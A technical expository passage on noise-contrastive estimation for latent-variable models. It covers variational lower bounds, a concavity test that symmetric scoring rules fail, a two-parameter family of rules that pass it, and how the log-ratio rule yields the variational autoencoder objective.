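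In their first experiment, they examined the approximate posteriors. The model had two latent variables and two observed ones, and each observed variable was the product of the latent variables plus noise with standard deviation 0.3. A neural network computed q, a Gaussian with no correlation between the latent variables, so q could not match the posterior exactly. When the contrastive noise had the same mean and covariance as the data, the fitted q resembled the one from standard variational inference. When the contrastive noise was much wider, the fitted q was slightly distorted unless there were many noise samples.

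The second experiment estimated the unknown standard deviation of one component in a mixture of two normal distributions, along with a scaling constant. The sum over z has only two terms, so Rhodes and Gutmann could compare their method, variational NCE, with NCE and maximum likelihood. They drew 500 true values between 2 and 6 and gave each method five random starting points. The errors of variational NCE fell as the sample grew and were comparable to those of NCE, which got stuck in local optima more often. But the family of q included the exact posterior, so the experiment did not test variational NCE with a family that excludes it.

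The third experiment was closer to practice, with missing values as the latent variables. Rhodes and Gutmann tried to recover which of 20 variables are directly linked in a normal distribution restricted to positive values. They simulated ten data sets of 1,000 samples for each of two kinds of graph, a ring and a ring with a few highly connected hubs, and deleted between 0% and 50% of the values at random. They used ten noise samples per data point, five draws of z, and a lognormal q, which cannot match the true posterior.

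They measured success by the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking of the possible links and 0.5 for guessing. Variational NCE beat NCE with each missing value replaced by its variable's mean, and by a wider margin when more values were missing. With at least 40% missing, NCE with mean replacement was hardly better than guessing. Approximate maximum likelihood did best with a carefully tuned step size, and about as well as variational NCE with other reasonable step sizes. The comparison with maximum likelihood is more informative, because mean replacement is a weak baseline that discards the information the observed variables carry about the missing ones.

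When data are missing, another method avoids the bound. Uehara, Matsuda and Kim (2019), in *Imputation Estimators for Unnormalized Models with Missing Data*, generate complete noise samples, so the noise term needs no sum over missing values. For each incomplete data point, they draw candidate values and weight them by their probability under the current model. They then solve the NCE equations with the weighted candidates and repeat the process. This method doesn't need a concave score function, provides confidence intervals and extends to cases where the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself. The updates may not converge for some rules, but Uehara and colleagues prove that they converge in large samples for the log-ratio rule if the starting estimate is good.

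Rhodes and Gutmann wrote that score matching could not handle latent variables. Uehara and colleagues extended score matching to missing data with the same weighting scheme, and *Score Matching With Missing Data* (2025) develops the approach further. In its experiments, deleting a missing variable from the model instead of integrating it out did much more harm in star-shaped graphs than in unstructured ones.

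### What survives of strict propriety

Suppose that a strictly proper rule has two concave terms and that some setting θ* of the model's parameters matches the data density. If the family of q contains the model's posterior at θ*, the bound equals the NCE objective there. At any setting that gives a different density, the bound is at most the NCE objective, and strict propriety makes that objective lower than it is at θ*. Maximising the bound therefore recovers the data density, even if the family does not contain the posterior at any other setting.

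This guarantee no longer holds if the family does not contain the posterior at θ*. Bamler and colleagues note that an approximate q introduces bias, and a small example shows how large the bias can be. Let z be 1 or 2 with equal probability, and let x be A or B. When z = 2, x is A with probability 0.9. When z = 1, x is A with an unknown probability t. A and B are equally common in both the data and the noise, so the correct value is t = 0.1. At this value, the model's posterior probability that z = 2 is 0.9 at A and 0.1 at B.

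Now force q to be uniform. Under the log-ratio rule, the noise term is −1 for every t because the model's probabilities add up to 1. The bound on the data term is

¼ log t + ¼ log(1−t) + constant,

which is largest at t = 0.5. The fitted model therefore gives A a probability of 0.7 instead of 0.5. Variational NCE with the same q and an exact noise term does slightly worse, with t ≈ 0.58 and a probability of about 0.74 for A. More data would not help, since these are population optima.

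The error arises because the bound equals the NCE objective minus the gap, and the gap depends on t. At t = 0.1 the posterior is far from uniform, so the gap is large. Raising t makes the posterior at B more even, which shrinks the gap by more than the worse fit to the data lowers the objective. A more flexible q reduces this effect, but changing the scoring rule cannot in general remove it.

### Another bound with the same name

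Work on f-divergences uses "variational" for a different lower bound, one that the logarithmic rule does satisfy. An f-divergence measures how far apart two distributions are by averaging a convex function of their density ratio. With the true ratio r* and the generator H(r) = r f1(r) + f0(r) from before, any classifier with predicted ratio r satisfies

E_noise[ H(r*) ] ≥ E_data[ f1(r) ] + E_noise[ f0(r) ].

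The difference between the two sides is the classifier's regret. (By convention, an f-divergence is zero when the distributions are identical, which requires subtracting the constant H(1) from both sides.) Reid and Williamson prove that every proper rule corresponds to an f-divergence in this way, and every f-divergence to a proper rule.

In *Estimating divergence functionals and the likelihood ratio by convex risk minimization*, Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan (2008) use this bound to estimate a divergence from samples. They maximise the right-hand side over a class of functions, and the maximum is exact if the class contains the optimal function. For the Kullback–Leibler divergence, they maximise the log-ratio objective plus one, E_data[log g] − E_noise[g] + 1, over positive functions g.

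For the logarithmic rule, the left-hand side is twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence minus log 4, so it ranges from −1.386 for identical distributions to 0 for distributions that never overlap. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is a symmetric relative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka (2016), in *f-GAN*, show that the original generative adversarial network uses this bound to train a generator to produce samples that a classifier cannot tell from data. When they fitted a single normal distribution to a mixture of normals, the bound reached 0.1226 for the Jensen–Shannon divergence, compared with a divergence of 0.1280 at the best possible fit. For the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the figures were 0.2801 and 0.2831.

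This bound needs a convex H, which every proper rule has, while the bound over q needs concave f1 and f0. For a rule that meets both conditions, the two bounds form a chain:

E_noise[ H(r*) ] ≥ J(θ) ≥ J(θ, q),

where J(θ) is the NCE objective of the model with parameters θ and J(θ, q) is its lower bound. Improving the model closes the first gap, and improving q closes the second. The logarithmic rule guarantees only the first inequality if one averages both of its terms over q.

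The generator in an adversarial network also has latent variables, which are the random numbers it turns into images or other data. But training it requires only samples, and a separate classifier estimates the ratio directly. In NCE the density model is the classifier, so every prediction requires the sum over z.

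## The concavity test, and why the logarithmic and quadratic rules fail it

The lower bound for latent-variable models requires f1 and f0, the two scores written as functions of the density ratio r, to be concave. Propriety does not ensure concavity, which depends only on the rule's ratio weight v(r). Every symmetric strictly proper rule, including the logarithmic and quadratic rules, fails a short test on v.

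### Three curvature conditions

The literature on scoring rules uses three curvature conditions, and a rule can satisfy one while violating another.

A rule is proper only if its generator G is convex. G(μ) is the expected score when the prediction equals the true probability μ, so the convexity of G describes how that expected score varies with μ. It does not describe how the score of a single example changes with the prediction, and changing the link does not affect it.

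Concavity in the model's raw output s makes training easier. A link s = ψ(μ) makes S1 and S0 functions of s. Reid and Williamson show that both are concave in s exactly when the average score of every finite sample is concave in the raw outputs (they use losses, so their condition is convexity). If s is also linear in the model's parameters, as in logistic regression, the objective is concave in the parameters and every local optimum is global.

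In the earlier example with logits s and s − 10, the quadratic rule had two local optima. The logarithmic rule is concave in the logit, so it has only one, near s = 7.8. The fit there is still poor because no value of s gives the true probabilities. The model predicts a probability above 0.999 where the true one is 0.2.

Concavity of f1 and f0 in the ratio r makes the latent-variable bound valid, because the sum over z enters both scores through r.

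A practitioner can always obtain concavity in the raw output by choosing a suitable link. By the chain rule, the slopes of the two scores in s are

dS1/ds = (1−μ) w(μ)/ψ'(μ) and dS0/ds = −μ w(μ)/ψ'(μ).

If ψ' = w, the derivatives of the two scores with respect to s are 1−μ and −μ. Both fall as μ rises, so both scores are concave in s for any proper rule. Buja and colleagues call this choice of ψ the canonical link. For the logarithmic rule, w(μ) = 1/(μ(1−μ)), and integrating it gives the logit, as *Tailoring Strictly Proper Scoring Rules for Downstream Tasks* (2026) notes. For the quadratic rule, the canonical link is s = 2μ, which confines the raw output to the interval from 0 to 2. A network that can output any number therefore needs a constraint that keeps its output in that interval.

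Changing the link cannot make f1 and f0 concave in r. A link changes only how the model represents a ratio, so Jensen's inequality still applies to an average of the same weighted ratios. If f0 is convex in r, this approach requires a different scoring rule.

### The test on the ratio weight

For a proper rule, f1'(r) = v(r), and the compatibility condition f0'(r) = −r f1'(r) gives f0'(r) = −r v(r). A differentiable function is concave exactly when its slope never increases. Therefore

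- f1 is concave exactly when v(r) does not increase with r;
- f0 is concave exactly when r v(r) does not decrease with r.

A rule has double concavity if it meets both conditions. When v is positive and differentiable, we can combine them. The derivative of r v(r) is v(r) + r v'(r), which must not be negative, so the test becomes

−1/r ≤ v'(r)/v(r) ≤ 0 for all r > 0.

The data score f1 requires v to stay level or fall as r grows, and the noise score f0 limits how fast it can fall. If r doubles, v can drop by no more than half. The linear-ratio rule, where v stays at 1, and the log-ratio rule, where v = 1/r and so halves each time r doubles, are the two extremes that the test allows.

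It helps to multiply the inequality by r and to write

e(r) = r v'(r)/v(r).

Economists call such a quantity an elasticity. It is approximately the percentage change in v when r rises by 1%. In these terms, the test is −1 ≤ e(r) ≤ 0.

We can also state the test in terms of the regret. At a point with true ratio r* and estimated ratio r, the Bregman divergence between the ratios is

H(r*) − r* f1(r) − f0(r).

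This is convex in the estimate r for every r* ≥ 0 exactly when f1 and f0 are concave. Reid and Williamson make the corresponding observation for probabilities. Every Bregman divergence is convex in its first argument, but only some are also convex in the second, for example the linear-ratio divergence, ½(r*−r)².

### Propriety follows from the test

Zach gives three conditions for a pair (f1, f0) to yield a proper rule with double concavity: both functions are concave, they satisfy the compatibility condition, and the resulting G is convex. The third condition follows from the other two.

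To see this, suppose that v(a) were negative at some ratio a. Since v does not increase, v(2a) ≤ v(a), and therefore

2a v(2a) ≤ 2a v(a) < a v(a).

So r v(r) would be lower at 2a than at a, which contradicts the concavity of f0. Hence v is never negative. Since w(μ) = (1+r)³ v(r), the weight function w is never negative either, so G is convex. Zach derives the inequality f1'(r) ≥ 0 from the same two conditions, but uses it only to show that f1 increases and f0 decreases.

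The same reasoning gives strict propriety. Suppose v(a) = 0. Since v does not increase, it cannot be positive to the right of a. Since r v(r) does not decrease, it cannot be positive to the left of a, so neither can v. As v is never negative, it must be zero everywhere, which makes both scores constant. Every other pair that passes the test has v > 0 at every ratio and is strictly proper. Reid and Williamson prove a similar result for losses that are convex in the probability itself.

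Passing the test also rules out bounded scores. For r above 1, the test requires v(r) ≥ v(1)/r. Integrating from 1 to r gives

f1(r) ≥ f1(1) + v(1) log r and f0(r) ≤ f0(1) − v(1)(r−1).

The reward for a data point therefore grows without limit as the predicted ratio grows, and the penalty for a noise sample grows at least linearly. This rules out the logarithmic, quadratic and boosting scores, which never exceed 0, and the spherical score, which never exceeds 1.

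### The same test in earlier work

Reid and Williamson's Theorem 24 answers the general question of which losses are convex in the raw output for a given link. The slopes above lead to it quickly. Write k(μ) = w(μ)/ψ'(μ), so that the slopes of the two scores are (1−μ) k(μ) and −μ k(μ). With an increasing link, both scores are concave in s exactly when (1−μ) k(μ) does not increase with μ and μ k(μ) does not decrease. Taking logarithms and differentiating turns these two requirements into

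−1/μ ≤ w'(μ)/w(μ) − ψ''(μ)/ψ'(μ) ≤ 1/(1−μ),

which is the condition in the theorem.

Checking the two scores separately is enough because the expected score at any η is a weighted average of them. *On the Universality of the Logistic Loss Function* (2018) uses this shortcut for the identity link, s = μ. It sets the true probability to 0 and to 1 in the second derivative of the expected loss, which gives the two bounds on w'/w.

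For the latent-variable bound, the relevant link is the odds, ψ(μ) = μ/(1−μ), because the raw output is then r itself. Its derivative is 1/(1−μ)², so k(μ) = (1−μ)² w(μ), and

(1−μ) k(μ) = (1−μ)³ w(μ) = v(r), μ k(μ) = μ(1−μ)² w(μ) = r v(r).

The requirements of Theorem 24 are now exactly those of the test on v. In terms of w, they read

2/(1−μ) − 1/μ ≤ w'(μ)/w(μ) ≤ 3/(1−μ).

Reid and Williamson define losses as non-negative. Every rule that passes this test has a reward with no upper bound, so adding a constant cannot make its loss non-negative. Their result still applies to these rules because its proof uses only derivatives.

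Zellinger derives a version for density ratios. There a function g converts the raw output into a ratio, and φ is the generator on the ratio scale, written H in the notation used here. The loss is convex in the raw output exactly when

−1/r ≤ φ'''(r)/φ''(r) − (g⁻¹)''(r)/(g⁻¹)'(r) ≤ 0.

If the raw output is the ratio, then g is the identity and the second fraction is zero. Since φ'' = H'' = v, only the test on v remains.

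Zellinger's method starts from the error measure a user wants to minimise, such as one that prioritises large ratios. This measure determines φ but not g, so g can be chosen to make the loss convex. Zellinger suggests s = φ'(r), which equals f1(r). The score for a data point is then the raw output s, which is linear, and the score for a noise sample has slope −r, which falls as s rises. The canonical link of Buja and colleagues instead sets the raw output to G' = S1 − S0, the difference between the scores. Both choices make every strictly proper rule concave in s.

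The slopes of these two links with respect to r are v(r) and (1+r) v(r). Zellinger omits a step of the chain rule and so gives the factor between them as (1+r)³ instead of 1+r. We can check the factor 1+r with the logarithmic rule, where v(r) = 1/(r(1+r)). Multiplying by 1+r gives 1/r, the slope of the logit log r. With the cubed factor, the link would violate Zellinger's convexity condition for ratios above 1/2.

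If we scale the rule so that v(1) = 1, integrating the test outward from r = 1 shows that v(r) must lie between 1/r and 1. These limits are necessary but not sufficient. For example, a weight with v(2) = 0.6 and v(3) = 0.9 satisfies them, but v rises between 2 and 3, so f1 cannot be concave there.

Reid and Williamson's Theorem 29 states that, for a general link, a loss is convex if and only if it respects limits of this kind. Their proof integrates the inequality on w'/w, which shows only that convex losses respect the limits. *Exp-Concavity of Proper Composite Losses* (2018) extends the analysis to a stronger form of convexity and describes the corresponding limits on the weights as necessary but not sufficient. Verifying that a rule passes the test requires checking the slopes, as in Theorem 24.

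### Where the familiar rules fail

For all four symmetric rules, v(r) falls with r, so the data score f1 is concave. The noise score f0 causes the failure in each case.

Under the logarithmic rule, r v(r) = 1/(1+r), which decreases as r increases, so the noise score −log(1+r) is convex everywhere. The penalty for assigning density to noise grows too slowly. Raising the model's ratio at a noise sample from 0 to 10 lowers the score by 2.40, but raising it from 10 to 20 lowers it by only another 0.65. If the score were concave, the second increase would lower it by at least as much as the first.

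Rhodes and Gutmann instead estimate this term by importance sampling. The best distribution to sample from is the model's posterior, which also makes the data bound exact.

The quadratic rule fails only for larger ratios. Here r v(r) = 2r/(1+r)³, whose derivative is

2(1−2r)/(1+r)⁴.

This is positive for r below 1/2 and negative above it, so the noise score −r²/(1+r)² is concave below r = 1/2, where the predicted probability of "data" is 1/3, and convex above it. Zach lists the quadratic rule among those that fail but does not say where it fails.

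The quadratic rule does not guarantee a lower bound even where the model's ratio at noise samples stays below 1/2, because Jensen's inequality involves the weighted ratios ρ(x,z), which can be much larger than their average. Suppose that q gives probability 0.99 to a latent value with ρ = 0.1 and probability 0.01 to one with ρ = 10.1. The average is r = 0.2, well inside the concave region, and the exact noise score is −0.028. The average of the scores is −0.016, which is higher, so it is not a lower bound. Relying on the concave region would require every weighted ratio to stay below 1/2, including those of latent values that q rarely samples.

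The spherical rule, like the quadratic rule, passes the test only at low density ratios. Its value of r v(r) is r(1+r²)^(−3/2), which rises until r = 1/√2 ≈ 0.707 and then falls, so its noise score is concave only for predicted probabilities up to about 0.41. The boosting rule, like the logarithmic rule, fails everywhere, because r v(r) = ½ r^(−1/2) falls for all r. Its noise score is −√r, which is convex.

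Using more noise samples does not change which rules pass. With ν noise samples per data point, the predicted probability is r/(r+ν), so the scores depend on r only through r/ν. Changing ν therefore stretches their graphs horizontally, which can move the point where the curvature changes sign but cannot make a convex curve concave. The quadratic noise score is concave only for r up to ν/2. For the logarithmic rule, the noise term becomes −ν log(1+r/ν), which is still convex. Its second derivative at r = 2 drops from 0.111 with ν = 1 to about 0.0096 with ν = 100, so the term is nearly a straight line over moderate ratios and averaging over z causes less error there.

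### No symmetric rule passes

The four failures have a common cause, which is the symmetry condition on the ratio weight, v(1/r) = r³ v(r).

Let h(r) = r v(r), the quantity that must not decrease if f0 is concave. For a symmetric rule,

h(1/r) = (1/r) v(1/r) = r² v(r) = r h(r).

For every strictly proper rule, there is some r greater than 1 with v(r) > 0, because the rule's weight has mass on every open interval. For this r, h(1/r) is r times as large as h(r), so h decreases somewhere between 1/r and r, and f0 is not concave. Therefore, no symmetric strictly proper rule can pass the test.

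For example, setting r = 2 in the equation gives h(1/2) = 2h(2). Under the logarithmic rule, the two values are 2/3 and 1/3. Equivalently, r quadruples between 1/2 and 2, so concavity requires v(2) to be at least a quarter of v(1/2), but symmetry makes it an eighth.

If v is differentiable, taking the derivative of both sides of v(1/r) = r³ v(r) at r = 1 gives −v'(1) = 3v(1) + v'(1), so e(1) = −3/2 whenever v(1) is positive. The test requires at least −1, so the symmetric rule fails it at r = 1. The noise score is therefore convex around a predicted probability of 1/2, however the rule scores more extreme predictions.

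Zach's argument for asymmetry uses only the compatibility condition, which the symmetric logarithmic rule also satisfies. The conclusion holds for rules with double concavity, but proving it requires that concavity.

Swapping the data and noise classes in a rule that passes the test gives a rule that fails it. If the original rule has elasticity e(r), the swapped rule has elasticity −3 − e(1/r). This lies between −3 and −2 when the original passes, so the swapped rule's noise score is convex at every ratio. For example, swapping the classes in the log-ratio rule gives f1(r) = −1/r and f0(r) = −log r. Adding the scores of a rule and its swapped version gives a symmetric rule, which also fails.

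The test even sets a minimum degree of asymmetry. Predicted probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 correspond to ratios of 1/9 and 9, which differ by a factor of 81. Over that range, v may fall by a factor of at most 81 and may not rise. Converting back with w = (1+r)³ v multiplies the comparison by 729, so

9 ≤ w(0.9)/w(0.1) ≤ 729.

Any rule that passes therefore weights a small error at a prediction of 0.9 at least nine times as heavily as an equal error at 0.1. The log-ratio rule attains this lower limit, and the linear-ratio rule attains the upper limit. A symmetric rule weights the two errors equally, so it fails the test.

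### The logit scale and the one rule that is concave on both

Many classifiers output the logit, s = log r when the classes are equally frequent. Since dr/ds = r, the slopes of the two scores with respect to the logit are

df1/ds = r v(r) and df0/ds = −r² v(r).

Concavity in the logit requires that r v(r) not increase and r² v(r) not decrease, which means the elasticity must satisfy −2 ≤ e(r) ≤ −1. Concavity in the ratio requires −1 ≤ e(r) ≤ 0, and concavity in the probability μ requires −1−2μ ≤ e(r) ≤ −2μ. For each of the six rules, the next table lists the predicted probabilities at which both scores are concave in the logit, in the ratio and in the probability.

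| Rule | Elasticity e, in terms of μ | Concave in μ | Concave in the logit | Concave in r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | −(1+μ) | everywhere | everywhere | nowhere |
| Quadratic | −3μ | everywhere | from 1/3 to 2/3 | up to 1/3 |
| Spherical | −3μ²/(μ²+(1−μ)²) | from 0.36 to 0.64 | from 0.41 to 0.59 | up to 0.41 |
| Boosting | −3/2 | from 1/4 to 3/4 | everywhere | nowhere |
| Log-ratio | −1 | up to 1/2 | everywhere | everywhere |
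| Linear-ratio | 0 | nowhere | nowhere | everywhere |

The logarithmic rule is concave in both the probability μ and the logit, which is partly why it is convenient for ordinary classifiers, but it is not concave in the density ratio. The quadratic rule is concave in μ everywhere, but in the logit only when μ is between 1/3 and 2/3. Outside that range, the score for one of the two labels flattens out as a function of the logit, so training corrects a confidently wrong prediction only weakly.

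The linear-ratio rule supports the latent-variable bound, but on the logit scale its data score is e^s, which is convex everywhere. A model with a linear logit is therefore not guaranteed to be free of false local optima under this rule.

Only one rule avoids this trade-off. Concavity of the noise score in r requires that r v(r) not decrease, and concavity of the data score in the logit requires that r v(r) not increase. Together they force r v(r) to be a constant c, so v(r) = c/r. Integrating f1' = v and f0' = −r v gives

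f1(r) = c log r + a and f0(r) = −c r + b,

with arbitrary constants a and b. For c > 0, this is the log-ratio rule, up to scale and added constants. The other two requirements also hold, since v(r) = c/r falls and r² v(r) = c r rises. The log-ratio rule is therefore the only strictly proper rule that is concave in both the ratio and the logit.

This combination is useful for models such as the Boltzmann machine, where log φ(x,z), the logarithm of the unnormalised joint density, is linear in the parameters θ. The logarithm of each weighted ratio is then

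log ρ(x,z) = log φ(x,z) − log Z − log p0(x) − log q(z|x),

which is linear in θ and log Z together if q is held fixed. Under the log-ratio rule, the data term of the bound is an average of log ρ, a linear function, and the noise term is an average of −ρ, a concave function of log ρ. The whole bound is therefore concave in θ and log Z, and a search over them with fixed q cannot stop at a false local optimum. Without the bound, the ratio contains a sum over z, and its logarithm is generally not linear in θ.

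Adjusting q with the model held fixed is also a concave problem if q can take any probabilities. Each latent value contributes a term of the form q f(a/q) to the bound, where a = m(x,z)/p0(x). The second derivative of this term with respect to q is a² f''(a/q)/q³, which is never positive for concave f. The bound is therefore concave in q for every rule that passes the test, whereas concavity in the model's parameters depends on the logit condition. Even under the log-ratio rule, the bound need not be concave in the model and q jointly, so alternating between the two can end at a local optimum.

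## Rules that pass the test and the objectives they give

The log-ratio rule, with v(r) = 1/r, and the linear-ratio rule, with v(r) = 1, are the two extremes that the concavity test allows. Zach joins them in a family with two parameters, whose ratio weight is

v(r) = (r+β)^(α−1), with α from 0 to 1 and β ≥ 0.

Setting α and β to zero gives the log-ratio rule, and setting α to 1 gives the linear-ratio rule for every β. A rule passes the test if its elasticity, e(r) = r v'(r)/v(r), stays between −1 and 0. Here

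e(r) = −(1−α) · r/(r+β),

and both 1−α and r/(r+β) lie between 0 and 1, so every member passes.

The elasticity is close to −(1−α) at ratios far above β, so α controls how fast the weight falls there. The weight is almost constant at ratios far below β, as under the linear-ratio rule, so a positive β removes the very large weight that 1/r gives to tiny ratios. With α = 0, the weight at r = 0.001 is 1,000 if β = 0 and about 1 if β = 1.

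### The two scores and a misprint

Integrating f1' = v and f0' = −r v gives, for α above 0,

f1(r) = (r+β)^α / α and f0(r) = (β − αr)(r+β)^α / (α(α+1)).

For α = 0 the two scores are

f1(r) = log(r+β) and f0(r) = β log(r+β) − r.

Zach's equation 34 gives the same functions for α above 0, shifted and rescaled so that both are zero at r = 1 and have slopes of 1 and −1 there. But Lemma 3, which introduces the family, has f0(r) = −(r+β)^(α+1)/(α+1). The derivative of this f0 is −(r+β)^α, but the compatibility condition requires −r(r+β)^(α−1), and the two are equal only if β = 0.

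The misprint matters to anyone who implements the lemma. With the printed pair, the slope of the objective at a point with true ratio r* is proportional to r* − β − r, so the best prediction is r* − β. A classifier trained with β = 1 would estimate a true ratio of 2 as 1, however much data it had. Zach's formula for the weight function w inherits the error and is correct only if β = 0 or α = 1. The correct weight is

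w(μ) = (μ + β(1−μ))^(α−1) / (1−μ)^(α+2).

The last column of the next table shows the weight each rule gives a small error at a predicted probability of 0.9, divided by the weight it gives the same error at 0.1. The test allows any ratio from 9 to 729.

| α, β | f1(r), for data | f0(r), for noise | v(r) | w(0.9)/w(0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 (log-ratio) | log r | −r | 1/r | 9 |
| 0, 1 | log(1+r) | log(1+r) − r | 1/(1+r) | 81 |
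| ½, 0 | 2√r | −⅔ r^(3/2) | 1/√r | 81 |
| 1, 0 (linear-ratio) | r | −½ r² | 1 | 729 |

The members with β = 0 were already known under other names. In density ratio estimation they belong to Basu's power divergence. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2025) describes how this divergence runs from the Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure (KLIEP) at α = 0 to least-squares importance fitting (LSIF) at α = 1. *A Unified View on Learning Unnormalized Distributions via Noise-Contrastive Estimation* (Ryu, Shah and Wornell, 2024) calls the same rules "asymmetric power" scores and uses an exponent equal to α+1. It focuses on the exponents 0, ½ and 1. Only 1, which gives the log-ratio rule, passes the concavity test. The exponent ½ gives the boosting rule, and 0 gives the log-ratio rule with data and noise swapped.

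### Adding rules together

Sums and positive multiples of rules that pass the test also pass. Adding the scores of two rules adds their ratio weights v. If neither v increases with r, their sum does not increase, and if neither r v decreases with r, the sum of the two does not decrease. Zach states as a corollary that the pairs with double concavity form a convex cone, which is a set closed under addition and multiplication by non-negative numbers.

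A practitioner can therefore combine two members of the family to get some of the advantages of each. The result need not belong to the family. For example, 0.9/√r + 0.1/r passes the test but is not of the form (r+β)^(α−1).

Some rules outside the family also pass the test. One has weight v(r) = 1 for ratios up to 1 and v(r) = 1/r above 1. Its noise score is −½r² up to r = 1 and ½ − r beyond, which is the negative of the Huber loss, commonly used to limit the influence of outliers. The family member with α = 0 and β = 1 has a similar but smooth weight, 1/(1+r), which is close to 1 for small r and to 1/r for large r.

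### The log-ratio rule and the variational autoencoder

With latent variables, each score applies to the weighted ratio ρ(x,z) = m(x,z)/(p0(x) q(z|x)), averaged over z drawn from q. For the log-ratio rule, the lower bound on the objective is

E_data E_q1[ log ρ ] − E_noise E_q0[ ρ ].

Writing out the second average shows that the noise density cancels:

E_noise E_q0[ ρ ] = Σ p0(x) q0(z|x) · m(x,z) / ( p0(x) q0(z|x) ) = Σ m(x,z),

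where the sums run over all x and z with p0(x) q0(z|x) > 0. If these include every pair to which the model gives positive probability, and the model is normalised, the sum is 1. The noise term is then −1 whatever the parameters are, and training can ignore it.

In the data term, log ρ = log m(x,z) − log q1(z|x) − log p0(x). The last part does not depend on the model or on q1, so it can go as well. What remains to be maximised is

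E_data E_q1[ log m(x,z) − log q1(z|x) ],

the ordinary evidence lower bound. If the model first draws z from a fixed distribution m(z) and then draws x from m(x|z), this equals

E_data[ E_q1[ log m(x|z) ] − KL( q1(z|x) ‖ m(z) ) ].

This is the training objective of the variational autoencoder, which consists of two neural networks. The encoder maps an input x to a distribution q1(z|x) over short codes z, and the decoder maps a code to a distribution m(x|z) over inputs. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction of x from its code. The second keeps the distribution of codes close to m(z), so that decoding codes drawn from m(z) produces realistic new examples.

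A variational autoencoder is therefore a classifier between data and noise, trained with a strictly proper rule, although its training uses no noise. Zach calls its objective a "variance-reduced" version of the noise-contrastive objective because it replaces a random estimate of the noise term with the exact value.

KLIEP uses the same simplification for models without latent variables. *Non-Negative Bregman Divergence Minimization for Deep Direct Density Ratio Estimation* (2020) describes KLIEP as the log-ratio objective with the estimated ratio constrained to be non-negative and normalised. *Learning density ratios in causal inference using Bregman-Riesz regression* (2025) explains that the estimated ratio must average to 1 over the noise for its product with the noise density to be a density. A normalised model satisfies this condition automatically.

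### Models that are not normalised

If the model supplies only an unnormalised function φ(x,z), the sum in the noise term is the normalising constant Z, which depends on the parameters θ. Training can no longer ignore the noise term, but it can fit the overall scale. Replacing m with cφ, where c is a free positive number, turns the bound into

log c + E_data E_q1[ log( φ(x,z) / (p0(x) q1(z|x)) ) ] − c Z.

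The derivative with respect to c is 1/c − Z, so the best scale is c = 1/Z. Substituting it gives

E_data E_q1[ log( φ(x,z)/Z ) − log q1(z|x) ] − E_data[ log p0(x) ] − 1.

The first average is the evidence lower bound for the normalised model φ/Z, and the other terms are constants. If q1 equals the model's posterior, this bound equals the log-likelihood, so optimising the scale recovers maximum likelihood, as it did for models without latent variables.

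In practice Z has to come from noise samples. Ryu and colleagues show that optimising the scale with a finite noise sample gives Monte Carlo maximum likelihood, an established method that inserts an importance-sampling estimate of Z into the log-likelihood. They also eliminate the scale for the other power scores. Let A be the data average of r^α and B the noise average of r^(α+1). For α above 0 and β = 0, the objective at scale c is c^α A/α − c^(α+1) B/(α+1), which is largest at c = A/B. Its value there is

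A^(α+1) / ( α(α+1) B^α ).

For the linear-ratio rule, maximising the objective over c gives A²/(2B), where A is the data average of r and B is the noise average of r². Maximising this over θ gives the same θ as maximising the original objective over θ and c together. The same algebra works for the latent-variable bound if A and B also average over q1 and q0 and use ρ in place of r.

### The robustified objective

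With α = 0 and β = 1, the scores are f1(r) = log(1+r) and f0(r) = log(1+r) − r. For a normalised model with full support, the average of the final −r is again −1. Dropping it leaves

E_data E_q1[ log(1+ρ) ] + E_noise E_q0[ log(1+ρ) ].

Zach calls this a "robustified" variational autoencoder because a badly modelled data point can lower the objective by only a limited amount. If ρ is one in a million, the log-ratio rule gives the point a score of −13.8, and the score falls without limit as ρ shrinks. Under the new rule the score is about 0.000001 and cannot fall below 0, so an outlier that the model cannot reconstruct has little influence on the fit. For other positive values of β, the lower limit is log β. The threshold also varies with the input x, because ρ compares the model's density with p0(x) q(z|x).

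This objective penalises density on noise through the requirement that the model be normalised, because raising the density at one point lowers it elsewhere. The noise term itself increases with ρ, so it appears to favour assigning density to noise, and Zach accordingly describes the objective as an attempt to reconstruct both data and noise well. Without normalisation, dropping −r would be an error, and scaling the model up could increase the objective without limit.

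### The linear-ratio rule as a squared distance

The third member has α = 1 and β = 0. Its data score is f1(r) = r, and the distribution q1 cancels from the average:

E_data E_q1[ ρ ] = E_data[ Σ_z m(x,z)/p0(x) ].

Only q0, used for the noise term, remains. To estimate the data term, one can draw z from the model's own m(z) and average m(x|z)/p0(x). The noise term is −½ Σ m(x,z)²/(p0(x) q0(z|x)). Completing the square shows that the whole bound equals a constant minus

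½ Σ ( m(x,z) − p1(x) q0(z|x) )² / ( p0(x) q0(z|x) ).

Training therefore brings the model's joint distribution of x and z close to the one obtained by drawing x from the data and z from q0. Errors count more where noise is rare. Zach's version of this formula omits the minus sign in front of the distance, which is needed because training maximises the objective.

Without latent variables, this is least-squares importance fitting (LSIF). *Non-Negative Bregman Divergence Minimization for Deep Direct Density Ratio Estimation* describes LSIF as minimising the average of (r−r*)² over the noise distribution. This average is twice the regret of the linear-ratio rule. If r is a weighted sum of fixed functions, the objective is quadratic in the weights, so solving a system of linear equations gives the optimum.

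Neural networks usually model log m(x,z), so this objective contains the exponential of the network's output, which makes it awkward to use. Zach considers it more natural to model the density itself when α = 1, and notes that density ratio methods typically do this with shallow mixture models.

### Experiments on images of digits

Zach tested some of these objectives on 784-pixel images of digits, first trying to make an autoencoder reconstruct the digit 1 badly and the other digits well. The noise distribution was a kernel density estimate built from images of 1s, so each noise sample was a randomly chosen image of a 1 with random noise added. The training data still contained many 1s. The autoencoder trained with the log-ratio objective reconstructed 1s poorly, whereas a variational autoencoder reconstructed them. The evidence is a set of example images, with no numerical measure.

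Such a network might help detect unusual inputs, since these are often reconstructed poorly. If the training data contain unwanted examples and a separate collection of such examples is available, it can serve as noise.

This experiment violates the theory's full-support condition because its encoder assigns each image a single code g(x) and q0 gives all other codes probability zero. The noise term becomes −Σ m(x,g(x)), which is no longer constant, and the objective is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound. The exact sum runs over all possible images and does not depend on the noise distribution if p0 is positive everywhere. The selective effect on 1s must therefore come from estimating the sum with a limited number of samples, nearly all of which look like 1s.

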